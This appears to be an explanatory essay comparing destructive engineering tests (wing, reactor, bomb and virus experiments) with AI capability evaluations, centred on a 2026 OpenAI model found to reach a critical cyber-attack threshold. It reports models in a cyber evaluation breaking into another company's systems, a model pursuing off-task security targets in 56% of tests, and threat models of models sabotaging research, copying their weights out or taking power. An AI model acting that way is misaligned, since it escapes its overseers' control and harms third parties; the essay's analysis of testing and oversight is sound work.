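# Why reaching an AI danger threshold is hazardous in a way that destroying a test specimen is not

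## Proof tests, destructive tests and AI capability evaluations

In destructive testing, engineers load a wing, beam, weld or pressure vessel until it breaks to learn how much others built like it can bear. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for a related purpose. Before releasing a model, they try to find out how much it can do, and especially whether it can do anything dangerous.

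In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 airliner until they broke, at 154% of the highest load expected in service, according to the caption of *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model, Astra, for its ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Boeing's test destroyed the wings, but Astra still had all the capabilities that had worried its testers after the tests ended.

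### Limit load, ultimate load and failure

A specimen is the article under test. It represents others built like it, and it is valuable mostly because of that likeness. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines prototype hardware, which is built for testing and never flies, as hardware made with the same drawings, materials, tooling and manufacturing processes as the flight hardware. A test result applies to the product only as long as the product still matches the specimen. Edition C of the US Air Force standard for airframes requires a manufacturer to test again if it makes significant changes to the design, material or production process after the test.

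Such tests are based on two loads. The limit load is the highest load that designers expect a structure to meet during its service life. The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a factor of safety. *Strength and deformation* (2010), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets the general factor at 1.5 for large aircraft. At limit load the structure may flex but must not suffer harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load it must hold for at least three seconds without failing, though it may stay bent afterwards.

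NASA considers a structure to have failed when it ruptures, collapses, deforms excessively or otherwise loses the ability to carry its specified loads or work as designed.

NASA also gives a formula for how far a structure exceeds its requirement, the margin of safety:

margin = (load the structure can bear) ÷ (limit load × factor of safety) − 1

The measured breaking load of the 777's wings gives a margin of 1.54 ÷ 1.5 − 1, or a little under 3%. If Boeing had stopped the test at 1.5, it would have known only that the margin was not negative.

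### Stopping short and going on to the break

A proof test loads an article to a set level below its expected failure point, which a sound article survives. NASA requires the load to exceed the limit load but stay below the yield strength, the point past which the material no longer springs back. Engineers can therefore test hardware that will fly, and NASA calls for a proof test of every unit where strength depends on workmanship. The USAF standard similarly lets an aircraft manufacturer skip the separate full-scale static test if it loads every aircraft that will fly to 115% of limit load and the authority buying the aircraft approves.

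*What is Destructive Testing?*, by the British welding and materials research organization TWI, defines a destructive test as one that continues until the specimen fails. Boeing tested a 787 wing box, the main load-carrying structure of the wing, this way. FlightGlobal reported that engineers raised the load in steps of 10% to limit load, continued in the same steps to 130%, and then increased it steadily until the structure broke where they had expected it to, somewhere beyond 150%.

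American rules for factory-built houses allow both kinds of test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Structural load tests*, a manufacturer may show that a wall or roof assembly is strong enough with a proof load test, in which the assembly carries its own weight plus 1.75 times the required live load (such as people, snow and wind) for 12 hours. The manufacturer may instead run an ultimate load test on at least three assemblies, adding load until each one fails or reaches a safety factor of at least 2.5. The proof test must use an assembly of the *minimum* quality that the factory produces, while the ultimate test must use assemblies of average quality. This makes sense because if the worst assembly passes at a set load, the better ones should too, whereas estimating the typical breaking point requires typical assemblies.

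Ultimate load tests on aircraft fall between proof tests and destructive tests, because a specimen can pass one and still be of no further use. The current Code of Federal Regulations, in *Proof of structure*, lets manufacturers rely on structural analysis where experience has shown the method to be reliable, and otherwise requires tests to loads high enough to verify how the structure behaves up to the required levels. It does not require them to break the structure. But the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in *Proof of Structure* (2014) that ultimate load tests often leave significant permanent deformation, so the number of specimens limits how many load conditions a manufacturer can try.

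The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State, reported that Boeing stopped its 787 test at 1.5 times limit load and eased the composite wings back down, because breaking them could have released unhealthy fibers into the air. Boeing probably meant to do the same with the 777X, but the skin under the center fuselage buckled and ruptured at 1.48 times limit load, 99% of the target. Testers who plan to stop short of failure can still reach it, because they do not control where the failure point lies.

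### How developers test what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, here usually something dangerous. Unlike a wing, a trained model is a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Testers can load one copy onto their servers, or a thousand if the hardware allows. An ordinary evaluation does not alter the weights, so each run (one attempt at one task) starts from the same numbers.

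Testers run the copy in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a sandbox with several layers: restrictions on what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI rebuilt its systems along these lines after July 2026, when models in one of its cyber evaluations broke into another company's systems.

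A language model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to tools to see whether it can act. A program passes the model's text to a command line or a code editor, returns the result, and lets the model continue for perhaps hundreds of steps. In a typical cyber task, the model gets software with a flaw and has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. A checking program then records whether the exploit worked.

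One run is limited evidence of what a model can do, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.02, a single test run will most likely show a failure, but an attacker who can try a hundred times and needs only one success has about an 87% chance of getting it.

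Repeated attempts are one part of elicitation, which also includes the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Elicitation matters because a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers wrote a poor prompt, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early. A success is clearer evidence, since it shows that the model has the ability, provided that it did not simply remember the answer. Testing a beam is easier because the hydraulic jack applies a known force and the beam responds without any elicitation.

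OpenAI's tests of Astra show that even a good score needs careful interpretation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model develops exploits from known flaws. The company suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data. So it built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, a program that runs code from web pages. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, on this set too, and used less text. A perfect score, whatever its cause, also cannot show how much more the model could have done.

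### Why testers switch safeguards off

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block misuse. For a capability evaluation they often remove some or all of these safeguards, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A capability evaluation that left the refusals in place would mostly measure how often the model refuses.

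Another reason is that the refusals failed in 8.5% of those tests, and a thief who copied the weights could try to remove the refusals altogether and would run the model without the surrounding classifiers. A developer can therefore use the model's skill without safeguards to judge how strong the safeguards have to be. OpenAI's published cyber scores for Astra reflect its performance under Daybreak Blue, an access program for defensive security work, rather than under the restrictions on ordinary users.

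Testers also remove safeguards to study what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. In one such test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible exploit tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT‑5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. Astra's result is reassuring about its conduct under those conditions, but it does not lower the estimate of what Astra could do if somebody directed it at such a target.

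The method is risky because the testers run the model in the state where it can do the most harm and rely on the sandbox to contain it.

### Danger thresholds

A danger threshold is the level of capability at which a model could cause severe harm unless further safeguards are in place. A model has crossed the threshold if its capability is at or above that level, whether or not anyone has measured it. Large developers publish their thresholds, and what they will do when a model reaches one, in documents often called safety frameworks.

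The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. By requiring safeguards during development, OpenAI acknowledges that a model can be hazardous before release.

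A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

"Many" has no number attached, and no scale shows when software counts as "hardened", so deciding whether the evidence meets these terms takes judgment. In Astra's case, the steps can be followed. ExploitBench starts from *known* flaws, so a perfect score there could not meet a condition about unknown ones. Stronger evidence came during the run on the newer V8 flaws, when Astra found two zero-days and used them in an attack, which the benchmark did not require. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and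 a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that got from a web page to running commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. These are strong results on two kinds of target. Extending them to "many" critical systems was a reasonable inference, but the company had to rely on judgment because no instrument could measure this.

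OpenAI's judgment also became firmer gradually. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities. On August 18, it reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On September 1, it said that it believed Astra met the threshold. Two days later, it released the model with added safeguards as GPT‑6 Astra, its first at the Critical level, as its *Safety overview* (2026) sets out. The company could have had a Critical model on its servers throughout that time, or for longer. Its formal procedure allows for this kind of judgment. As OpenAI explained when it updated the framework, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and an internal advisory group reviews the report and makes a recommendation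 to the leadership.

Loose wording is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The scores depend on how the raters read the companies' documents, so a company may be more exact in private than on paper. The paper also recommends building safety margins into thresholds, because dangerous abilities can arrive unexpectedly. A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the level at which testers stop or act and the level they believe to be dangerous.

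OpenAI's thresholds may change. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching levels that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023. OpenAI was still using the Critical label on November 5, when it gave the label to a newer model, GPT‑6 Cyber, and released that model to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

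Does the case for loading a specimen until it fails also justify testing AI models until one proves dangerous? If it does so only partly, how can developers learn where a danger threshold lies without building and running a model that has crossed it?

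## When breaking a specimen is worth its cost

A manufacturer that breaks a wing on purpose is buying a number, and it pays with an expensive article, a test rig and the engineers' time. This is usually a good trade, because five things are usually true:

1. Failure damages only the specimen and the test rig.
2. The manufacturer can replace the specimen.
3. The specimen matches the articles that people will use.
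4. Engineers can observe the failure and explain it.
5. The specimen is inert once it has broken.

The test result is useful because the specimen resembles the product and the engineers can explain why it broke. The manufacturer can accept losing the specimen because it can build another. The damage stays inside the rig and the broken pieces do nothing further, so the only costs are those of the specimen and the test.

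### The decision rule

If all five premises hold, a manufacturer should run a destructive test when

value of information > cost of the specimen + cost of the test.

The value of information from a test is the expected gain from deciding with the result rather than without it. If no possible result would change the design, the price or the operating limits, the test has no value for the manufacturer's decision.

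In a hypothetical example, a company is about to sell a large batch of beams for warehouse shelving. Its engineers think there is a 10% chance that the design is too weak. Selling a weak design would lead to a $6 million recall. Strengthening every beam before sale would remove the danger and cost $400,000.

Without a test, selling the beams as they are has an expected cost of 10% of $6 million, or $600,000. Strengthening them costs $400,000, so the company should strengthen them, even though they are probably fine already. Now suppose the company can break one beam and learn for certain whether the design is weak. It will then pay the $400,000 only in the 10% of cases where the design is weak, for an expected cost of $40,000. The value of information is $400,000 − $40,000 = $360,000. If the beam costs $10,000 and the test $50,000, the company's net expected saving is $300,000.

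A $60,000 test is no longer worth buying if the company is already 99.9% sure that the design is sound. Selling the beams untested then has an expected cost of only $6,000, and no test could save more than that.

The test is also worth less if the specimen is a poor match for the product. Suppose the factory makes the test beam with unusual care, so that a weak design passes one time in five. The company would then sell a weak design in 2% of cases (expected cost $120,000) and strengthen one in 8% of cases ($32,000). The value of information falls from $360,000 to $248,000. If a weak design passed more than about half the time, the test would not be worth its $60,000 cost.

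### Two wings taken to failure

Aircraft makers pay to destroy much larger specimens. In a report on Boeing 757 testing, The Seattle Times wrote that Boeing routinely destroyed one airplane of each model to see whether it was as tough as the engineers claimed.

For the 777, Boeing tested the second aircraft off the assembly line. On January 14, 1995, its engineers spent two and a half hours bending the wings upward by about 25 feet, until they snapped under a load of 500,000 pounds, according to Aviation Week. The wings broke at 154% of limit load. Boeing's *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*, the caption to a picture of the tests, gives the structure's strength as more than twice its design limit load. That is hard to reconcile with the company's own figure of 154%, which is much better supported and also appears in The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test*.

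Boeing could have stopped at 150%. Glende (1997), chief engineer for the aircraft's systems, wrote in *The Boeing 777* that the company tested the wings to destruction "to determine available margins for growth". Boeing was planning a family of 777s with takeoff weights from 506,000 to 660,000 pounds and was studying further versions. A heavier version usually puts more load on the wing, so designers could use any spare strength they measured to work out how much of the existing structure they could keep. The margin of just under 3% left little room for growth, but that was useful to know before designing a heavier aircraft.

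The break also checked Boeing's calculations, and Aviation Week reported that the wings failed at the forecast point. This check matters for every part of the aircraft that Boeing never breaks. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing also designed the later test of the 787 wing box to validate its analytical models of the structure.

Early in 2006, Airbus tested the wings of the A380 in France. They held at limit load, but both cracked between the engines at the same moment before reaching ultimate load, with the tips more than 24 feet above their resting position, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006). FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture* and AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* both give the load as 1.45 times limit load. The AVweb article adds that this was 3.3% short of the target, which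 was 1.5 times limit load.

Airbus learned that its computer model had been accurate to about 3%, which was not accurate enough. AIN suggested that earlier efforts to save weight may have left no margin for error. A 3% error would have gone almost unnoticed in a wing designed to reach 160%, but it meant that a wing designed to reach exactly 150% failed the test.

Airbus then strengthened the wing. Kingsley-Jones reported that it fitted a small package of reinforcements to aircraft already on the production line, starting with the first A380 for Singapore Airlines. It planned to modify the wings already delivered to the assembly line, and later to machine the extra strength into the basic components. The European Aviation Safety Agency had approved the approach, but not yet the modifications themselves.

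Airbus did not break a second pair of wings. Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of its majority shareholder EADS, told reporters that the test would "not be redone" because the company already had enough evidence that the wing was good, according to Flight International. Airbus had not tested the reinforced wing, so the claim that it would reach 150% rested on calculation. Relying on the calculation was fairly reasonable, because the break had just shown how far to trust it and the gap to close was small. Nobody should have accepted the same argument if the wings had failed at 110%.

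Both companies could learn this much because they had instruments all over the structure. *A350 XWB passes ultimate load wing test* (Fredericks, 2014) reports that when Airbus tested the wing of its next airliner, the A350, it recorded strains in real time through more than ten thousand measurement channels. With strain records, engineers could trace where the A380 wing had begun to give way and reinforce that part instead of the whole wing. Otherwise, Airbus would have known only the load at which the wing broke.

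### Energy that leaves the rig

The decision rule does not account for harm to bystanders. This hardly matters for most wing tests, although their effects can reach beyond the rig. When the 777X fuselage burst during its test, a passenger door blew out and fell to the factory floor. Workers in the next bay heard the explosion, and one told reporters that the ground shook. Boeing had chosen to pressurize the cabin to about 10 pounds per square inch, which The Columbian notes this test does not usually require. The engineers and six FAA observers were watching from a control room.

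Air made that failure more violent, and because of the same hazard, engineers usually test a pressure vessel by filling it with water and pumping up the pressure. Compressed gas would put the same load on the steel, but if the steel gave way, the gas would keep expanding and push the pieces outward. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy, and its pressure collapses as soon as a crack opens.

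The energy stored in water at pressure *P* in a vessel of volume *V* is roughly

*E* = *P*²*V* ÷ 2*K*,

where *K* is the stiffness of water, about 2.2 billion pascals. For a gas that expands too fast to exchange heat with its surroundings, the energy is

*E* = *PV* ÷ (γ − 1) × [1 − (*P*₀ ÷ *P*)^((γ − 1)/γ)],

where *P*₀ is the pressure of the atmosphere and γ is 1.4 for air. Take a vessel of one cubic meter at 100 times atmospheric pressure. Filled with water, it stores about 23 kilojoules. Filled with air, it stores about 18 megajoules, some 800 times as much, or the energy in a little over 4 kilograms of TNT.

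Engineers therefore prefer to test with water and use gas mostly for vessels that cannot support the weight of water or must stay dry inside. When they do use gas, they know the pressure and volume beforehand, so they can calculate the most energy a burst could release. The damage may extend beyond the rig, but that energy limits it, so engineers can keep everyone far enough away.

### A reactor destroyed on purpose

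In July 1954 scientists from Argonne National Laboratory destroyed a small nuclear reactor, BORAX-I, at the government's reactor testing station in the Idaho desert. In earlier experiments they had pulled out control rods quickly to start a surge of power. Each time, the water in the core boiled, the steam slowed the chain reaction, and the reactor shut itself down. They wanted to know what would happen if the surge was too fast for the steam to stop it, so they ejected a control rod by remote control and let the surge run.

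The explosion was bigger than they had predicted. It melted most of the fuel, burst the reactor tank and scattered radioactive debris around the site. Spent fuel stays radioactive for a long time, and cleanup workers eventually buried much of the wreck where it stood.

Two of the five premises failed here, but the test was still defensible by the standards of its time. The scientists misjudged the size of the explosion, but public safety never depended on that estimate. The reactor was small and had run only for short periods, so it contained relatively little long-lived radioactive material. The operators were at a distance, the station covered hundreds of square miles, and few people lived nearby. Even if everything in the core had escaped, the harm would have had a limit that the scientists could estimate in advance.

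### A bomb that exceeded its prediction

Earlier the same year, on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. In this test, people's safety did depend on the forecast. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction, but they wrongly treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. Very fast neutrons also split lithium-7, and one of the products is tritium. More than half the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, so a large part of the material they had treated as nearly inert served as fuel.

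Radioactive fallout fell on Rongelap and other inhabited atolls to the east, and the authorities did not evacuate Rongelap's people until about two days later. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, outside the declared danger area. All 23 of the crew developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. The larger yield and the wind, which carried the cloud toward people, both contributed to these exposures.

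Six megatons was the designers' best estimate, not an upper bound, and it depended on their being right about which reactions would take place. To get an upper bound, they would have had to calculate how much energy the bomb could release if every material in it that might react did so. That figure would have been well above 15 megatons, and a danger area based on it would have been much larger. The BORAX-I scientists' prediction was also wrong, but they had arranged the test so that if they were wrong, they would lose little more than the reactor.

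### A dispute over a virus

A flying piece of steel slows down, and fallout spreads out and decays. But a virus that infects one laboratory worker can multiply, so the harm from a failure may grow after the experiment ends.

This possibility led to a long dispute about bird flu. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. As *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts, two laboratories made versions that spread more easily between mammals, in order to find genetic markers that would help health authorities recognize a dangerous strain in nature. This resembles a destructive test, which brings about the feared event under controlled conditions to learn how far away it is. In early 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in the work, but the pause lasted more than eight months. In October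 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the funding pause and tried to put numbers on the risk. They defined risk as probability times consequence, which in this case comes to

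expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × share of people infected × world population × share of those infected who die.

The estimated chance of a laboratory infection came from US records of laboratories handling dangerous agents, which showed 4 infections over 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3 (the second-highest level of containment), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of influenza outbreaks gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would escape control. Multiplying these gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year of starting a pandemic. Past pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about 7 billion when the estimate was made. The assumed death rate among those infected ranged from 1% to 60%.

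They concluded that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and that the expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The 2 million figure looks like a slip, because their lowest inputs, 24% of 7 billion people and a death rate of 1%, give about 17 million deaths. The expected toll of 2,000 is consistent with 17 million, so the error probably does not affect the final range.

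Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two laboratories, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, replied that these figures described ordinary laboratories and not his. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, began with the same US records and noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus. He took the rate as less than 1 in 70,000 per person per year and then reduced it step by step:

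- by a factor of 10 for sealed cabinets, trained staff and working in pairs;
- by 65% because he vaccinated his workers against the virus;
- by 80% because anyone exposed would receive an antiviral drug at once.

That left fewer than one infection in a million years for a laboratory of ten people. He started from the same 5% to 60% for the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. He divided that range by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the hospital would quarantine the worker, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

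| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier, for his own laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | about 0.2% | below 0.0001% |
| Chance that the infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Both together, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | less than 1 in 33 billion |

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 30 million. Fouchier called his result "negligible", since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

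In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 for better facilities "arbitrary". Fouchier himself had written that nobody knew the size of the improvement and that he was assuming it. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the infection before it spreads, which has not always happened. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some protections twice, because workers in many of the laboratories used to estimate the original infection rate already received vaccines and drugs.

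Their best argument was about accidents that bypass the safeguards altogether. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had taken dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed that it was harmless or free of contamination. The material ended up in a different building from the sealed cabinets and vaccinated workers. Fouchier had multiplied together the factors by which each safeguard reduced the risk, as if a single mistake could not defeat several safeguards at once. If even one accident in ten thousand bypasses them all, nearly all the risk comes from that one, and his remaining factors hardly matter.

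A good safety record could not settle the question either. If an accident has probability *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so *n* years without an accident rule out only higher rates. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to 0.15% a year, not far below the 0.2% that Fouchier was disputing. Laboratories would need about 3 million laboratory-years without an accident to support a rate of one in a million by experience alone.

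Fouchier also doubted that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread well among people. He may be right, but a test is less useful, as well as safer, when the specimen does not represent the thing that people fear. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which only a quarter of the strains made in ferrets are dangerous to humans. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which they still considered exceptionally high. But if health authorities relied on the ferret results, three quarters of the strains they pursued would not be dangerous to humans.

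The two sides also disagreed about the value of the information. Fouchier pointed out that natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the last century, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This is probably true, but a laboratory adds to the natural risk, and that added risk is justified only if the experiments help prevent natural pandemics. In 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby had seen no effect of the H5N1 experiments on pandemic preparations. They also argued that the experiments should be compared with other influenza research that the same money could buy, most of which carries little or no such risk. By that argument, the decision rule should count only what a dangerous test reveals beyond what a safer one would. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, derived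 a similar condition from the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments: an experiment that endangers life needs benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method could provide.

*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) explains that the National Institutes of Health later hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to make an independent assessment. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm's report suggested a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a pandemic. Because this figure covers the whole country, it implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated. It is still hundreds of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's figure for his own laboratory. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired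 infections* counts 14 laboratories working on modified bird flu viruses of this type as of 2017. At a risk of 0.01% per laboratory per year, they would together have a 1.4% chance of starting a pandemic within ten years, and at 0.1% the chance would be 13%.

### A known limit on the loss

To cover cases like these, the decision rule needs another cost:

value of information > cost of the specimen + cost of the test + (probability of outside harm × size of that harm).

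In the invented example, the shelving company was $300,000 ahead after paying for the beam and the test. If a snapping beam could not do more than $300,000 of damage outside the rig, the company could run the test without estimating the probability of damage, because the test would pay for itself even if the damage was certain. If the possible damage was $300 million, the company would need to know that the probability was below one in a thousand. At $300 billion, it would need to be below one in a million. The influenza dispute shows how hard it is to establish a probability like that, even for experts who start from the same records.

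A total in money also doesn't show who is harmed. The shelving company would presumably have to compensate anyone it injured. But the people of Rongelap got nothing from Castle Bravo that could make up for the fallout, and they had no say in whether the test went ahead. A favorable total is not enough to justify a test that does that kind of harm, which is another reason to want a firm limit on what a test can do to people outside it.

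An upper bound is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Engineers can trust the bound for a gas-filled vessel because it follows from pressure, volume and well-tested physics, and nothing unexpected about the steel can increase the energy inside. The bound for BORAX-I was less exact, but it was based on the contents of the core and the distance to the nearest people. The planners of Castle Bravo relied on an estimate that a single mistake about lithium could invalidate. For a new flu virus, the only certain upper bound is the size of the human population, which is too high to help anyone decide whether to make the virus.

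Destroying a specimen is justified when testers know an upper bound on the loss. Being a structure does not make a specimen safe to destroy, since a vessel full of compressed air is a structure and its failure can kill people across the yard. A reactor is far more dangerous than a beam, but Argonne could still blow one up in the desert because the loss there was bounded. Testers who cannot set such a bound have to look for the limit without reaching it, as pilots do when they test an aircraft for flutter and physicists do when they bring a reactor toward criticality.

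## Why a dangerous AI model is not a broken specimen

An AI model that reaches a danger threshold has gained an ability, whereas a beam that reaches its limit in a test rig loses the strength that made it useful. In a capability evaluation, the worrying result is that the model completes the attack the testers assigned.

This difference does not settle whether the test was worth running. Engineers can justify a destructive test when the five premises hold, or at least when they know an upper bound on the loss. Some of the premises hold better for a model than for a wing.

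### Crossing, discovery and harm

When a wing breaks in a test, the load exceeds the structure's limit, the engineers learn where that limit is, and the damage occurs, all within about a second. With an AI model, these events can be months apart. Training takes the model past the danger threshold, because training sets the weights, and a test may reveal this later. Harm, such as a cyberattack, may come before the discovery, after it, or never.

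Training changes a model's weights in small steps, and no visible break marks the step that takes the model past the threshold. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), on their site AI as Normal Technology. An explosion clearly showed the builders of the atomic bomb that they had reached their goal, but no comparable event would mark the arrival of AGI. In Astra's case, OpenAI took more than three weeks to go from being unable to rule out a crossing to believing that one had happened.

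A model that has crossed a danger threshold can be hazardous even if nobody runs it again. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, explains why in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A developer can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it, but the weights still exist after training stops and could be stolen. Crossing the threshold therefore begins a period of risk, and a test that detects the crossing gives the developer a chance to make that period safer or shorter.

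### What remains after the test

When Boeing tests a wing until it breaks, it loses the wing. Evaluating an AI model takes staff and computing time, but an ordinary evaluation leaves the model unchanged, so the developer has nothing to replace. In the decision rule for destructive tests, the cost of the specimen therefore falls to about zero, and the decision depends almost entirely on the possible harm outside the test.

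An AI evaluation, however, can become less reliable with use. *Improving the safety of AI evals* (McKernon and Shovelain, 2023), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, calls evaluations a finite resource because a model can learn from them. A model retains nothing from a run that doesn't change its weights, but a developer may use the results in further training, or the tasks may end up in a later model's training data, as OpenAI suspected had happened with ExploitBench. Boeing, by contrast, can load a second wing in the same rig and get an equally good measurement.

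A stopped model does nothing, but anyone with a copy can start it again at full ability, whereas a broken beam can't regain its strength. The debris from BORAX-I was also dangerous after the test, but radioactive material becomes less dangerous as it decays, while a stored copy of a model keeps its full ability.

Deleting a dangerous model ends the hazard only if every copy is deleted. A developer may have backups, versions saved partway through training, and copies in several data centers. The model's outputs can also outlast it. For example, an exploit it wrote will keep working until somebody fixes the flaw it targets.

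Even after a thorough deletion, the developer still has the code, data and staff to train a similar model, and others may develop one independently. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many organizations already share the code, data and methods needed to build capable models. Deleting a dangerous model probably gives the developer and everyone else more time to prepare, but it does not permanently prevent people from recreating the capability.

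### Who is in danger

METR contrasts powerful AI with cars, toys and medical devices. Those products mainly endanger the people who buy them, so a crash test or clinical trial before sale protects most of the people at risk. A powerful model can endanger the public before its developer releases it. Somebody may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research, copying its weights to outside computers or recruiting human supporters. METR therefore compares AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take strict precautions long before anyone uses the results.

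The account of ordinary products is a little too simple, since cars also kill pedestrians, but it holds for testing because a car in a locked test hall does not. METR published its argument in January 2025, when the danger from unreleased models was mostly a forecast. The break-in from OpenAI's cyber evaluation came eighteen months later.

A model has no equivalent of the upper bound that engineers can calculate for a pressure vessel. The closest measure is the amount of computation used in training, and some policymakers have proposed regulating models above 10²⁶ operations. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that nobody had a meaningful basis for choosing that number. Even a well-chosen number would only roughly indicate what a model can do, and would not cap the damage it could cause. Testers who want such a cap have to base it on which computers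 the model can reach and who will read what it writes.

### An exact copy in a different situation

An AI developer can test an exact copy of a model's weights, so the specimen matches the product more closely than any test wing matches the wings that fly.

The comparison is weaker once the conditions of use matter. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in the setting where people will use it, which for a self-driving car means particular roads, speed limits and weather. Safety work on the most advanced AI models usually considers the model apart from any one use. Aircraft designers can state a limit load because they know roughly how airlines will fly the aircraft. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable knowledge of what users will ask it to do or what tools they will connect to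 it.

It is harder to test how an AI model will behave than what it can do. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that he wished AI safety research were more like car safety research. A carmaker can crash test cars and get a fairly good indication of what would happen in a real crash. If the tests miss something, the usual worst case is a handful of accidents followed by a recall. Karnofsky doubts that tests can give the same assurance about an AI system that may later be able to take power from the people testing it.

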